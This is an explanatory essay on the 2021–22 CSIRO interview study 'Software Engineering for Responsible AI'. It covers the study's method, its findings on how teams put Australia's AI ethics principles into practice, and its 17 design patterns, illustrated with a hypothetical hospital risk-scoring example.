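# "Software Engineering for Responsible AI", the 2022 CSIRO interview study and its design patterns

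## The study, its authors and how the interviews were done

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), by Lu, Zhu and colleagues, is an interview study of how people who build AI systems deal with ethical principles in their work. Its six authors worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers about how they handled the Australian Government's eight AI Ethics Principles, published in 2019, in real projects. They concluded that practice falls short of the principles and proposed reusable engineering solutions to narrow the gap.

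The study took up a familiar complaint that AI ethics principles do not tell developers what to do. Lu and colleagues write that governments, companies and other organisations have issued nearly 100 AI ethics guidelines, with a fair degree of agreement among them. But a developer who reads that a system should be fair does not learn which data to collect, which test to run or whom to consult. Operationalising a principle means turning it into steps that a developer can carry out and check. Lu and colleagues use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for AI that meets both ethical and legal requirements, because they think law usually sets the minimum standard of behaviour and ethics the maximum.

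### CSIRO and the six authors

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is a government body that does research for itself and for outside clients in fields such as health, agriculture, the environment and biosecurity. All six authors belonged to Data61, its data and digital arm. Data61 was formed in 2016, when CSIRO's digital research programme merged with National ICT Australia, according to PEAN's *Data61*, a government web page. CSIRO is now phasing out the name as it combines Data61 with its manufacturing unit to form CSIRO Technology (CSIRO, 2026).

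Qinghua Lu is the first author and, by Douglas's account, led the project. At the time she headed Data61's team on software engineering for AI (Donnellan, *Spotlight on Women in Tech*, 2022). Liming Zhu, the second author, later ran Data61 and is now a research director at the agency (CSIRO, *Dr Liming Zhu*). The third author, Xiwei (Sherry) Xu, works on software architecture, the high-level design of software systems (CSIRO, *Dr Sherry Xu*). Jon Whittle had been director of Data61 since mid-2020. David Douglas, whose background is in political philosophy and the ethics of technology, conducted interviews and helped to analyse the transcripts. Sanderson, the last author, works on machine learning, AI ethics and numerical software. The paper does not attribute any finding to a single author. Lu, Zhu and Xu all work on how to build software, which may help explain why the paper treats ethics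 largely as an engineering problem.

### The eight principles

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out the following:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: an AI system should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: it should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: it should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
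- Privacy protection and security: it should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: it should work reliably for its intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is affecting them significantly or dealing with them, and to understand what it is doing and why.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
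- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

In 2026 the principles remain voluntary. The six practices in the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) have replaced them as the government's main advice to industry. The prime minister announced separate, binding rules for AI companies in November, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

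### Terms from software engineering

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given context. A process pattern changes how a team works, for example by requiring it to document every data set in a standard form. A product pattern is a feature of the system, such as a switch that lets an operator turn off the AI component.

Engineers also distinguish what a system does from how well it does it. If a hospital wants software that ranks patients by risk, producing the ranking is a functional requirement, while keeping the records secure and giving dependable results are non-functional requirements. Engineers already know how to specify, design for and test qualities such as security and reliability, so they can use the same methods for any ethical principle that can be treated as a non-functional requirement. Lu and colleagues think that privacy,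 security, reliability, safety and fairness can be treated this way fairly well. They suggest treating wellbeing and human-centred values as functional requirements, though they found little work on how to do so. They regard transparency, contestability and accountability as matters of governance, for which developers need new patterns.

Much of the paper concerns the system level, meaning the whole product, including its non-AI parts and their connections, rather than the AI model alone. The paper describes development as starting with requirements and then splitting into two tracks. One track designs, builds and tests the ordinary software, while the other prepares data, then trains and evaluates the model. The tracks meet again when the team deploys the system. From then on the team uses MLOps ("machine learning operations"), a set of practices for deploying, monitoring and updating machine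 learning systems in use. These practices matter more here than in ordinary software because some AI systems keep learning from new data, so the system in use may come to differ from the one the team tested. The team also has to check outcomes as well as outputs, because a model can score well on accuracy and still fail to bring the benefit it was commissioned to provide.

The paper distinguishes trustworthiness, a system's ability to meet the ethics principles, from trust, a user's own estimate of that ability. The estimate can be too low or too high, so a doctor may ignore a sound risk score or rely too heavily on a poor one.

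### One set of interviews, several papers

The study exists in two versions. The preprint, dated 19 November 2021, is the full text, with the method, 13 numbered findings and the tables of patterns. The two-page proceedings version, Lu, Zhu and colleagues' *Software engineering for responsible AI* (2022), is on pages 241–242 of the "Software Engineering in Practice" volume of ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering. Its abstract condenses the findings to four. In the preprint's abstract, the authors promised "concrete, operationalised guidance", but in the later one they described their list of patterns as "preliminary". The preprint contains the evidence, but the later wording better reflects how much the authors were finally prepared to claim for the patterns.

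Two companion papers draw on the same 21 interviews. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) has the same six authors as the ICSE paper and discusses the interviews by stage of development. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) discusses them principle by principle and ends with recommendations for organisations. Its ten authors do not include Xu or Zhu. Because all three papers use the same interviews, a point that appears in each of them is still supported by only one study. The companion papers also describe parts of the method that the preprint leaves out.

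### Who took part and what they were asked

The interviews ran from February to April 2021. The team sent a call for participation across CSIRO and then asked interviewees to recommend others, a technique known as snowballing. They stopped interviewing at saturation, when further interviews seemed to bring no new perspectives. The main condition for taking part was reporting substantial use of AI in research or development work, where "use" meant designing, developing or implementing systems with AI components.

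Ten of the 21 interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Five (about 24%) were women. The group was senior, with eight team leaders and four group leaders. The others were four senior research scientists, two principal research scientists, a principal research engineer, a research scientist and a postgraduate student. People in senior posts can speak about whole projects and dealings with clients, but they may be further from daily coding, and only one interviewee had "engineer" in the job title. All 21 worked for one agency, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the results generalise.

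Each person received a summary of the eight principles before the interview. This ensured that everyone knew them, but the study therefore cannot show which ethical issues the interviewees would have raised unprompted. Three project members, one each from machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics, conducted each interview together, in person or by video. The interviews lasted from about 22 to about 59 minutes, with a median of 37.

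Both companion papers describe the interview protocol. Each participant first chose which of the eight principles were most relevant to their work. The interviewers then took the top three or four and asked how each had come up in that work, how the participant had addressed it, and what tools or processes would help. They also asked follow-up questions about machine learning, software development and ethics. At the end, participants could raise dilemmas that the principles did not cover.

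An internal ethics committee approved the protocol and the rules for removing identifying details from the transcripts, and every participant gave informed consent. These precautions mattered more than usual because the interviewees were telling colleagues about the shortcomings of their own projects, and Whittle, one of the authors, was the director of Data61. Lu and colleagues report that the interviewers had no prior contact with the interviewees, but some interviewees may still have been more guarded than they would have been with an outsider.

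### From transcripts to findings

The researchers analysed the transcripts in two ways. One was thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages and grouping them under themes. The themes here were the eight principles, fixed in advance, so a remark about encrypting patient records would go under privacy. This let the researchers count how often each principle came up, but it left no obvious place for concerns that fit none of the eight.

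In open card sorting, the analyst starts with no categories, sorts remarks that seem to belong together into piles, and names the piles afterwards. For the ICSE paper, this grouped the remarks by stage of work: the overall development process, requirements, design and implementation, and deployment and operation. The 13 findings follow that order.

According to Sanderson and colleagues in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, the three interviewers analysed the transcripts independently, using one method or the other, then cross-checked and merged the results. They kept to what people had said and did not look for unspoken assumptions. The cross-check gives some protection against one analyst's bias, although none of the three papers' methods sections reports how often the analysts agreed. For each category, Lu and colleagues chose what they judged "the most meaningful comments". The findings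 refer to "some" or "many" interviewees without giving numbers, so a reader usually can't tell how many people held a given view.

### How often each principle came up

The exception is a table in which the preprint gives the number of interviews that touched on each principle. Here it is in descending order:

| Principle | Interviews (of 21) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and Safety | 19 | 90% |
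| Transparency and Explainability | 18 | 86% |
| Privacy Protection and Security | 17 | 81% |
| Accountability | 13 | 62% |
| Human, Societal and Environmental Wellbeing | 11 | 52% |
| Fairness | 10 | 48% |
| Contestability | 8 | 38% |
| Human-Centred Values | 3 | 14% |

The table shows how many interviews covered each principle. The researchers did not audit any projects, so the first row does not mean that 19 people had built reliable systems, and the last does not mean that 18 had disregarded human rights. Participants chose principles relevant to their own work, so the table does not rank the principles by moral importance. For example, a scientist who forecasts grass yields might not choose fairness, even if they think it vital in loan decisions.

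The counts sum to 99, or about 4.7 principles per interview. If all 21 people picked three or four principles, their picks account for between 63 and 84 of the 99. The other 15 to 36 must have come up in some other way, through a follow-up question or because one topic led to another. A principle could therefore score low because few people picked it among their top four. At the median interview length, 4.7 principles also leave only about eight minutes for each.

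A count of interviews also shows only whether a subject came up, not how long people spent on it. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* describes privacy and security as the most discussed requirements, yet they are third in the table. The principles also overlapped. One participant saw contestability as largely a matter of whether a system's decisions can be interpreted, which others would classify as explainability. With 21 interviews, each person accounts for almost five percentage points, so the order of the top three, each one interview apart, is not meaningful. The gap between those three and human-centred values is too large to dismiss in the same way.

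Sanderson and colleagues offer some explanation for that distance in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. One participant said that "values are often implicit" in projects, and another thought the principle applied less where people have no direct contact with the AI system. Human-centred values came up mostly in discussion of projects that CSIRO staff had created with Indigenous groups and built on Indigenous knowledge, where the cultural setting was part of the design problem from the start.

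## The case that practice falls short of the principles

If an ethical principle is a requirement like any other, a development team should assess the risk of breaching it, state what would count as meeting it, design the system to meet it, and check that the system still meets it in use. Lu and colleagues conclude that practice falls short at each step. Their four main findings are that teams assess ethical risk once and then forget about it, omit ethical requirements or state them too vaguely to verify, neglect the design of the whole system, and want to monitor systems after deployment but have little guidance on how to do it.

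These shortcomings make each other worse. A team can't monitor a requirement that nobody has defined, and an alarm is of little use if operators can't switch off the AI component. If the four findings are right, one more checklist or test would not solve the problem.

The evidence is weaker than the argument. Several of the 13 findings rest on one or two quotations, and the preprint does not report how many interviewees supported any of them. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study* (2026) notes that guidelines in the field generally avoid prescribing a number of interviews, and that there is little evidence on how researchers decide they have done enough. Twenty-one interviews therefore break no accepted rule. They can establish that a problem exists and show what it looks like, but the headline findings use words such as "often" and "mostly", which imply that the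 problem is common, a claim only a count could support.

The 13 findings follow the stages of work, so some fit only loosely under a headline. Lu and colleagues refer to interviewees by number (P1, P2 and so on).

### Risk assessed once

Lu and colleagues describe current practice as a "done-once-and-forget" type of risk assessment, done at one particular step of development. Their main example comes from interviewee P10, whose project had undergone a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a project might expose personal information. They think a single assessment is not enough for AI systems, which are highly uncertain and may keep learning. If a hospital assessed a risk-scoring model in January and then retrained it every month on new patient records, by December the assessment would describe an outdated version of the model.

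The first assessment may also miss a lot. Another of the 13 findings is that AI is often hard to explain, which makes a detailed risk assessment difficult. P16 favoured designing systems to fail safely but warned that "there's only so much you can think ahead" about how they might fail.

Sanderson and colleagues report that interviewees used risk to judge how much oversight, accountability, reliability and explainability a system needed. If the risk estimate is wrong because the assessment is outdated, the team may get all four wrong too.

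P10's example supports only half of the finding, because it shows that a team carried out an assessment but not that the team then forgot about it. In another remark, P10 described contacting a privacy officer about a possible problem with personal data and then alerting the client, which suggests that at least some teams dealt with risks as they arose. The companion paper has better evidence of forgetting. Interviewees told Sanderson and colleagues that a lack of continued oversight after deployment made reliability and safety hard to maintain. They also gave examples of people using systems in settings the systems were not designed for, a risk that can arise even if the model never learns anything new.

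### Requirements that nobody can check

One interviewee, P9, described how a project leader might present a project as using machine learning to improve grass yield forecasts, and added, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit." Lu and colleagues use this to illustrate their second main finding. The environmental benefit was a reason to feel good about the project, but nobody had turned it into something the team could test.

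"Software Engineering for Responsible AI" recommends that teams specify ethical requirements as outputs (what the system produces) and outcomes (what happens as a result). A team building a grass forecast might require that its error stay below a stated limit (an output) and that farms using it overgraze less land (an outcome). Without such targets, nobody can tell whether the project has failed to benefit the environment. Wellbeing is also likely to lose out to accuracy whenever the two compete for time or money, because accuracy has a numerical measure.

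P9's remark is weak evidence for a claim about ethical requirements in general. It concerns how a leader "might" frame a project, and the project could have had environmental targets that P9 did not mention. Other interviewees described concrete ethical requirements. P13's team had to check its data to make sure there was "not a single frame with a person in it", which is a privacy requirement that anyone can verify. Even wellbeing can become a requirement when someone influential asks for it. P7 said that a client cared about the environment partly because the client's customers had their own requirements. The finding is therefore more convincing for broad aims such as wellbeing than for privacy, where teams already know from law and established practice what to check.

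Lu and colleagues also conclude that AI projects need to combine requirement-driven development, in which a team builds to a specification, with outcome-driven development, in which it tries out a model, looks at the results and refines it. This is sensible advice, since an ethical requirement can easily get lost in a project that never writes a full specification. But P2, who described the outcome-driven cycle as "continual", was talking about improving a model's performance, and Lu and colleagues made the connection to ethics themselves.

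Lu and colleagues also found that people often confused a system's trustworthiness with users' trust in it. The confusion matters because a team can gain users' trust without improving the system. P18 recalled that nobody at a first meeting with stakeholders seemed to ask how well the algorithm predicted. The stakeholders wanted to see the interface and a couple of patients' risk profiles. The researchers recommend that teams build trustworthiness into the process and the product, and separately give users evidence of it.

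Making every requirement verifiable would help a team build a system well, but it wouldn't settle whether the team should build it, which concerned some interviewees. P11 and P12 worried about uses such as facial recognition and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. P11 said that "everybody has a comfort line" on such work, and that this had nothing to do with privacy, fairness or the other principles. Several interviewees pointed out that the principles don't cover where people should and should not use AI.

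### The neglected system

Lu and colleagues argue that ethical requirements, like security or reliability, affect many parts of a system at once. Their third main finding is that few people had explored how to design for these requirements at the architecture level. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly that most AI researchers work on algorithms, while the problems affect every component and the whole engineering lifecycle.

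"Software Engineering for Responsible AI" gives a good reason to look beyond the model. Joining AI to other components can produce behaviour that none of the parts shows alone. Interviewee P12 gave an example from drones, in which a remote pilot flicks the switch that should disable the system and nothing happens because the communications link has failed. The team needed to think about the switch, the radio link and the AI together, since better training data would not have helped.

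The quotations show both awareness and neglect of the issue. P14 said that the AI in one project did not just sit in the middle but "actually had to sit within the system." The employer may also matter, because scientists at a research agency often build models that others will deploy, and they may think less about the finished product than engineers at a software company would. The complaint about tools has firmer support, at least in one case, because P13's team had to search its images for people by hand. Lu and colleagues infer a general lack of tools for checking ethical requirements throughout development.

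"Software Engineering for Responsible AI" treats the use of AI as a major design decision. A team could choose a simpler method, and P21 pointed out that statisticians have traditionally used linear models whose parameters they can interpret. If the team uses AI, it has to decide whether operators can switch the component off while the system is running, or limit it to making suggestions instead of decisions. P18 described a medical system in which clinicians could send a patient for further review even when the model had not flagged that patient as high risk.

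Vendors often assemble products from commercial and open-source components, so Lu and colleagues suggest that attaching ethical credentials to those components would increase trust. P13 agreed that certificates help, "as long as there is standardisation around it", and P12 compared them with the certification of aircraft hardware. But the suggestion is in tension with the researchers' own argument about systems, because if combining components creates new behaviour, certifying each component does not guarantee that the product is safe or fair.

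Interviewees also wanted to reuse trained models and pipelines (the chain of steps that prepares data and trains a model), because building them from scratch takes time and money. P13 wanted to adapt whole architectures so that a team could train them on new data sets. Reuse can build up technical debt, the future maintenance work that shortcuts create, which may eventually make a system less reliable. It also carries old design choices into new settings. A way of filling in missing values that did no harm in a crop model could be unfair in a medical one, so a team that reuses a pipeline has good reason to repeat the risk assessment.

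### Trade-offs and the dispute over explainability

Interviewees gave several examples of principles conflicting. P1 noted that aggregating records to protect privacy loses information about how the data are distributed. P11's team restricted the variation in its data to make a signal easier to find. That can make a model more reliable for the cases it covers, but the model may be unfair to anyone outside them.

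Developers usually follow one principle and override the others, Lu and colleagues conclude. The researchers would prefer a balanced trade-off, with stakeholders making the final decision about values and risks. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) call letting one principle dominate a "winner-takes-all approach". They acknowledge that it is simple and takes little effort, but object that the team never properly evaluates the risks and benefits. In their example, a bank identifies customers by voice and could make the system 10% more accurate by adding facial images. A team that always puts accuracy first would add the images without asking whether the improvement justifies collecting more personal data. The earlier companion paper adds that designers and developers should not have to make such decisions alone.

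The interviews show that these conflicts occur but provide much less evidence of how teams usually settle them. The quoted remarks do not establish who made the decision or whether anyone consulted the people affected. Some interviewees also described more careful approaches. P3 suggested federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without handing over their data, which reduces the conflict between privacy and reliability. P18's team had sometimes chosen a model with "slightly lowered performance" because the team could explain its predictions. This looks more like a balanced trade-off than one principle overriding another, because the team knew roughly what it was giving up and thought the explanation was worth it.

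Not every interviewee valued explanations so highly. P11 held that people need explainability only until they know the risk. P2 held a similar view and made a comparison with air travel, since few passengers could explain how an aircraft works. The preprint credits P14 with the remark that explainability is "just a temporary thing until people know it works", but a companion paper credits the same words to P11, so they should not count as a separate person's view. P17, like P18, gave explainability more weight.

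If the purpose of an explanation is to reassure users, P11 has a strong case, since years of reliable operation could reassure them just as well. But Sanderson and colleagues point out that explanations may still be needed for verification and troubleshooting after users have understood how a model works. A patient who wants to challenge a risk score also needs to know how the system produced it, however good its average record is. P11's argument therefore works better for a grass forecast than for a decision about a particular person.

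Lu and colleagues discuss explainability mostly in terms of trust. They found that teams adapt explanations to users' background, culture and preferences to increase trust. This is one of the few findings that describe something practitioners already do well. The finding leaves P11's objection largely unanswered, because P11 agreed that explanations help build trust and only denied that people would always need them.

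### Monitoring after deployment

Some interviewees wanted to keep checking systems after release. P7 wanted technology that would let clients measure what a system was doing, prove they were complying with the rules, and receive a warning when they were close to exceeding a threshold. P18 supported regular updates in medicine because a model built on ten-year-old data does not represent the current risks of a disease, and said a team should at least recalibrate it on newer data. P4 worried about mismatches between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in operation.

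Lu and colleagues see in this a strong desire for continuous monitoring and validation against ethical requirements, but existing practice offers little guidance on how to do it. Even a system that never learns after release needs this monitoring. P18's model could stay unchanged for ten years and still become less accurate because patients and treatments would change. A warning like the one P7 wanted could prevent a breach that an annual audit might only discover months later.

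The interviewees wanted monitoring, but the authors added two steps of their own. P18 and P4 were concerned with whether a model remains accurate and suitable for its purpose, which falls under reliability. Neither remark shows how a team would monitor fairness or respect for human rights, which would first require an agreed measure. P7's warning depends on someone setting a threshold, so it would not help a project with ethical aims as vague as those in P9's example.

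"Software Engineering for Responsible AI" also attributes the gap between principles and practice to the tools. The preprint says that MLOps practices provide limited guidance, while the proceedings version by Lu and colleagues refers to "current operation practices". The later wording suits the evidence better, because the interviewees quoted on monitoring described what they needed and did not assess particular MLOps tools.

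The last of the 13 findings deals with record-keeping. An AI system's data, model, code and configuration all change over time, and Lu and colleagues want teams to record which versions belong together. If a patient disputes a score from last March, the team needs the model it was using then, along with the data, code and settings that produced the score. P17's team already kept its software under version control, which stores earlier revisions, but the code alone would not be enough to reconstruct the score. P2 wanted a log that nobody could alter after something had gone wrong. P15 wanted to record what the system recommended, what users did instead and how it turned out, so that the team could judge both the system and the people who overrode it.

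### Who is responsible after handover

The interviewees also disagreed about whose job monitoring was. P12 thought the people who create a technology were as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. P11 rejected long-term responsibility, saying that whether a system works in ten years is "not under our control". P13 thought this kind of accountability did not apply to projects still in research and development.

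In response, Lu and colleagues report that "responsible" can have at least three meanings: behaving in a socially acceptable way, having a duty to do something, or being answerable for a result. They want teams to consider all three when writing requirements. P11, for example, could accept a duty to build a system carefully but still refuse to answer for its results a decade later. P12's drone pilot has a duty to stop the aircraft but may not be able to, so it is unclear whether the pilot, the operator or the developer should answer for a crash.

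P11 has a point, because developers can't maintain a system they no longer have access to. But if they hand over a model that its users can't inspect or retrain, and then disclaim responsibility, there may be nobody who can notice it getting worse. Accountability is even harder to assign when systems keep learning. Sanderson and colleagues note that a fault caused by user-supplied data blurs the boundary between the developers' accountability and the users'. P2 thought the problem already existed and could get more complicated after deployment, and wanted a framework for deciding who is responsible when a wrong prediction causes a loss.

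## The case that design patterns can help

Lu and colleagues listed 17 design patterns to address the shortcomings they found. The patterns cover tasks from writing an ethical requirement to recording what a system did before an accident.

### Why patterns

Lu, Zhu and colleagues thought the existing guidance was either too general or too narrow. Ethics principles cover the whole subject but leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms", as they put it in their later and much larger collection, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023). Research on algorithms is far more precise, but they point out in their roadmap that it concentrates on the few principles that researchers can define mathematically, such as privacy and fairness.

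Differential privacy is an example of the algorithmic approach. Developers add random noise to the computation. Sanderson and colleagues explain that this keeps the trained model from depending too much on any one person's data. Developers can also prove how strong the protection is. But nobody has a comparable formula for respecting a person's autonomy, and a proof about the model won't protect patients if a hospital leaves their records on an open server.

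The 2023 catalogue gives some idea of how uneven the coverage was. It classifies 40 responsible AI tools and guidelines from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon by the principles they address. Two address contestability, one addresses accountability, and none addresses human-centred values or wellbeing.

A pattern can cover matters with no mathematical definition, such as who may overrule a risk score, and still be specific enough to implement. It should also describe the solution's drawbacks, which a checklist seldom does.

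The approach assumes that ethical problems recur in similar enough forms for one team's solution to help another. That is plausible for record-keeping, because a bank and a hospital both need to know which version of a model produced a decision, but less plausible for human-centred values. P14, who had worked with Indigenous groups, complained that designers often build a prototype "to be deployed everywhere" without considering the setting. A catalogue of reusable solutions could encourage the same habit unless it states where each solution fits.

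### The template

The preprint describes every pattern under the same seven headings. Categorisation is the kind of pattern, and scope is the part of the work it covers. Under alignment with the principles, the authors rate the pattern's relevance as High, Medium or Low. Mechanisms are the specific techniques that make the pattern work, such as a log that nobody can alter. Applicability covers the circumstances that suit the pattern, so a team should find an answer to P14's complaint there. Consequences are the benefits and drawbacks, and known uses are existing products or projects that use the technique.

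Most of this is standard in software engineering, where authors usually document a pattern's context, problem, solution, consequences and uses. The ratings against ethics principles are the main addition.

### The 17 patterns

Five of the patterns apply throughout a project, and the rest belong to a particular stage.

| Stage | Pattern | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | Extensible, adaptive risk assessment | Repeats and extends the ethical risk assessment as the system or its setting changes |
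| All stages | Ethical credentials | Provides proof that a system, component or person meets ethical standards |
| All stages | Bill of materials | Lists every component with its version and supplier |
| All stages | Standardised documents | Describes data, models and other artefacts in a common format |
| All stages | Integration of requirement-driven and outcome-driven development | Combines building to a specification with experimenting to improve results |
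| Requirements | Verifiable ethical requirements | Writes each ethical requirement so that someone can check it |
| Design | Joint design of AI and non-AI components | Plans the model and the surrounding software together |
| Design | AI mode switcher | Lets people turn the AI component on or off during use |
| Design | Decision mode switcher | Lets people choose whether the AI decides or only suggests |
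| Design | Federated learner | Trains a shared model without pooling the data |
| Design | Human-centred interface | Presents explanations in a form that suits the users |
| Design | System-level simulation | Tries out the whole system in simulated conditions |
| Implementation | Construction with reuse | Builds from existing AI components that meet ethical requirements |
| Implementation | Testing of ethical requirements | Runs tests for ethical requirements as well as for ordinary functions |
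| Deployment | Controlled deployment | Manages how a new version reaches users, for example by starting with a small group |
| Operation | Continuous validator | Checks the running system against its ethical requirements |
| Operation | Audit black box | Records what the system and its operators did |

Some of these patterns apply existing ideas to a new purpose. Aircraft have carried black boxes for decades, and software companies already use bills of materials to trace security flaws. This strengthens the case for the patterns, since engineers know how to build such things.

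### How five of the patterns work

To make an ethical requirement verifiable, a team adds acceptance criteria, which are conditions that a person or a machine can later check. In the 2023 catalogue, Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any requirement that nobody can check. This keeps vague promises out of the specification. The drawback they give is that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to validate with numbers. A team that followed the advice too literally could therefore delete the requirements that the interviewees mentioned least. It would often do better to specify a procedure. For example, "the community's representatives must approve each use of its data" contains no measurement, but anyone can check whether the approval exists.

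The decision mode switcher changes how much authority the AI has. In one mode the system carries out its own decision, and in another it makes a suggestion that a person can approve or override. Some versions also have a fallback, which returns the system to its state before the decision. People may be more willing to use a system if they can disagree with it, and P15 thought it was hard to get them to trust one that gave them no choice. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) includes these functions in the AI mode switcher and lists reduced efficiency among its drawbacks. Human review takes time, and although a fallback can reverse a change in a database, it can't undo an operation on a patient.

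With a federated learner, a central server sends the current model to each participating institution. Each one trains the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these into a new shared version and repeats the process. It commonly weights each institution by its number of records, so a hospital with 3,000 patients would have three times the influence of one with 1,000. This protects privacy because the records stay where they are. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* lists sampling bias and reduced performance as drawbacks. Bias could arise from the weighting, because a model trained mostly on records from a large city hospital may work poorly for a small rural one.

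P3, who suggested this kind of arrangement for genomic data, said the methods already split the genome across several machines, "Not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient." The privacy benefit was partly a by-product of making the analysis faster. Teams may adopt the pattern more readily because they can justify it by its speed, but the remark is not evidence that anyone chose it for ethical reasons.

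The audit black box continuously records sensor readings, the system's internal state, its decisions, what the operators did and what happened next. Investigators can use the record to work out why an accident or near miss occurred. The team must decide in advance what to record and where to keep it, such as in a log that nobody can alter. The stated benefits are accountability and traceability, and the stated drawback is the risk to privacy. A detailed record of a medical system's decisions, for example, is another collection of sensitive patient data.

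A continuous validator compares a running system's results with its ethical requirements on a schedule the team sets. It sends an alert when the system breaches a requirement, so the team can correct or retrain the model before the problem grows. But Lu and colleagues concede that it is poorly suited to risks that are hard to quantify.

### A worked example

Several of the patterns could be used together in a system like P18's, which flagged high-risk patients and let clinicians override it. The interviews give few other details, so the purpose and all the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

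Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who are likely to need an emergency admission within a year. The requirement "identify high-risk patients fairly" is too vague to check. The team could instead require the system to flag at least 85% of the patients who go on to have an emergency admission, with no patient group more than five percentage points below the overall rate. The team would also need to limit the total number of flags, say to 15% of all patients, because otherwise the system could meet both requirements by flagging everyone.

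The team tests the model on the records of 10,000 past patients, 500 of whom had an emergency admission. The model flags 1,400 patients (14%), including 430 of the 500, so its detection rate is 86%. It passes both of those tests. But it flags only 78 of the 100 rural patients who had an emergency admission. That rate of 78% is eight points below the overall rate, so the model fails the fairness requirement and the team has to improve it before release.

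An equal detection rate is only one definition of fairness. Sanderson and colleagues warn that an algorithm can't satisfy several definitions at once, and advise the project team to agree on one with clients and stakeholders at the start. Correct flags don't help patients if nobody acts on them, so the hospital also needs a requirement for outcomes, such as a fall in emergency admissions.

Next, the team designs the override. Clinicians see the score, the main reasons for it, and a warning if the patient differs greatly from those in the training data. P3 suggested this kind of warning as an aid to judgement. If important test results are missing, the system gives no score and explains why. Clinicians can add any patient to the review list, which is the only kind of override P18 described. The team decides separately whether clinicians can also remove a flagged patient, because an unnecessary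 addition takes some staff time while a mistaken removal could mean a missed illness.

The system records each override and its result. Suppose clinicians add 60 unflagged patients in three months, and the reviews find that 24 of them are at high risk. The team can then look for what the 24 cases the model missed have in common. It can't treat 24 as the total number of misses, because nobody reviewed most of the other unflagged patients.

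After release, the team watches both the incoming data and the accuracy of the predictions. Sanderson and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for changes in the data, such as an increase in missing values. If a laboratory changes its software and the share of missing blood results rises from 2% to 12%, the alert can go out the same day. Accuracy takes much longer to check, because the hospital must wait a year to learn whether a prediction was right.

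When the results arrive, the validator compares the predicted risk with the actual admission rate. A group of 1,000 patients with an average predicted risk of 20% should have about 200 emergency admissions. If there are 270, the model has underestimated the risk by seven percentage points. The team has set a limit of five points, so the validator triggers recalibration, which adjusts the scores to fit recent results. A patient who would have scored 20% might now score 27%.

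Recalibration usually leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so if the model has started to rank the wrong patients highest, the team needs to retrain or rebuild it. P18 also thought this might be necessary to make proper use of newer data. In either case, the team should repeat the original tests, including the one for rural patients, before releasing the new version.

Teams still need judgement when they use the patterns. If clinicians treat the flagged patients successfully, fewer of them will need emergency care and the model's predictions will look too high. Automatic recalibration would then lower the scores of the patients who benefited most from being flagged. The team has to allow for the effect of treatment, and a general-purpose validator won't do that by itself.

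### Ratings and known uses

The preprint gives no method for its High, Medium and Low ratings. A reader can't tell what separates High from Medium, or whether the authors rated the patterns independently and compared their answers. The ratings can help a team find patterns to consider, but they don't measure how much a pattern would help.

*Responsible-AI-by-Design* replaces the three levels with "Yes" and "N/A", which avoids false precision but can still mislead. The black box has a "Yes" for privacy even though privacy is its listed drawback, so a "Yes" means that the pattern affects a principle, perhaps for the worse. The federated learner has "N/A" for fairness, although sampling bias is one of its listed drawbacks. A team that chose patterns from the ratings alone could miss both problems.

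The known uses show that a technique exists, or that someone is working on it, but not that it makes systems more responsible. In the 2023 catalogue, the uses of the AI mode switcher include Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers can override, and a Baidu minibus with a staff member on board to supervise it. Neither entry records how often people intervened in time. For the black box, the catalogue cites RoBoTIPS, a project that was still aiming to develop one for social robots.

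Known uses still show a sceptical manager that a proposal is technically feasible, and they give developers something to copy. But software engineers generally expect a pattern to be a solution that has already worked, and for several of these patterns the published evidence doesn't show that.

### From a list to a catalogue

Lu and colleagues soon expanded and reorganised the list. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* describes 14 product patterns and links them to points in a system's life. For example, users check ethical credentials before a system starts work, and auditors consult the black box after a failure. To justify the change, Lu and colleagues criticise earlier guidance as ad hoc and poorly connected to the states of a finished product, and cite their own ICSE paper there.

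The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue draws on a multivocal literature review, which covers material from companies and governments as well as academic research. The review included 205 academic sources and 69 others. The figure of 69 understates the amount of non-academic material, because company sources were grouped together and 13 Microsoft tools were counted as one.

The review has a much broader base than 21 interviews at one agency. But a source qualified if it presented a solution or tool for responsible AI, and it did not have to show that the solution worked. The review is therefore good evidence that many people have suggested these practices, but weak evidence that they are effective.

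The catalogue also added governance patterns, which apply to whole industries and organisations as well as to development teams. They include regulation, certification, ethics committees and staff training. One of them, the role-level accountability contract, addresses the interviewees' dispute over responsibility after handover. The parties agree in advance who will answer for a system's misbehaviour. P11 could use such a contract to limit a developer's responsibility to a fixed period, if someone else agreed to take over. Lu and colleagues warn that these contracts may put employees under stress.

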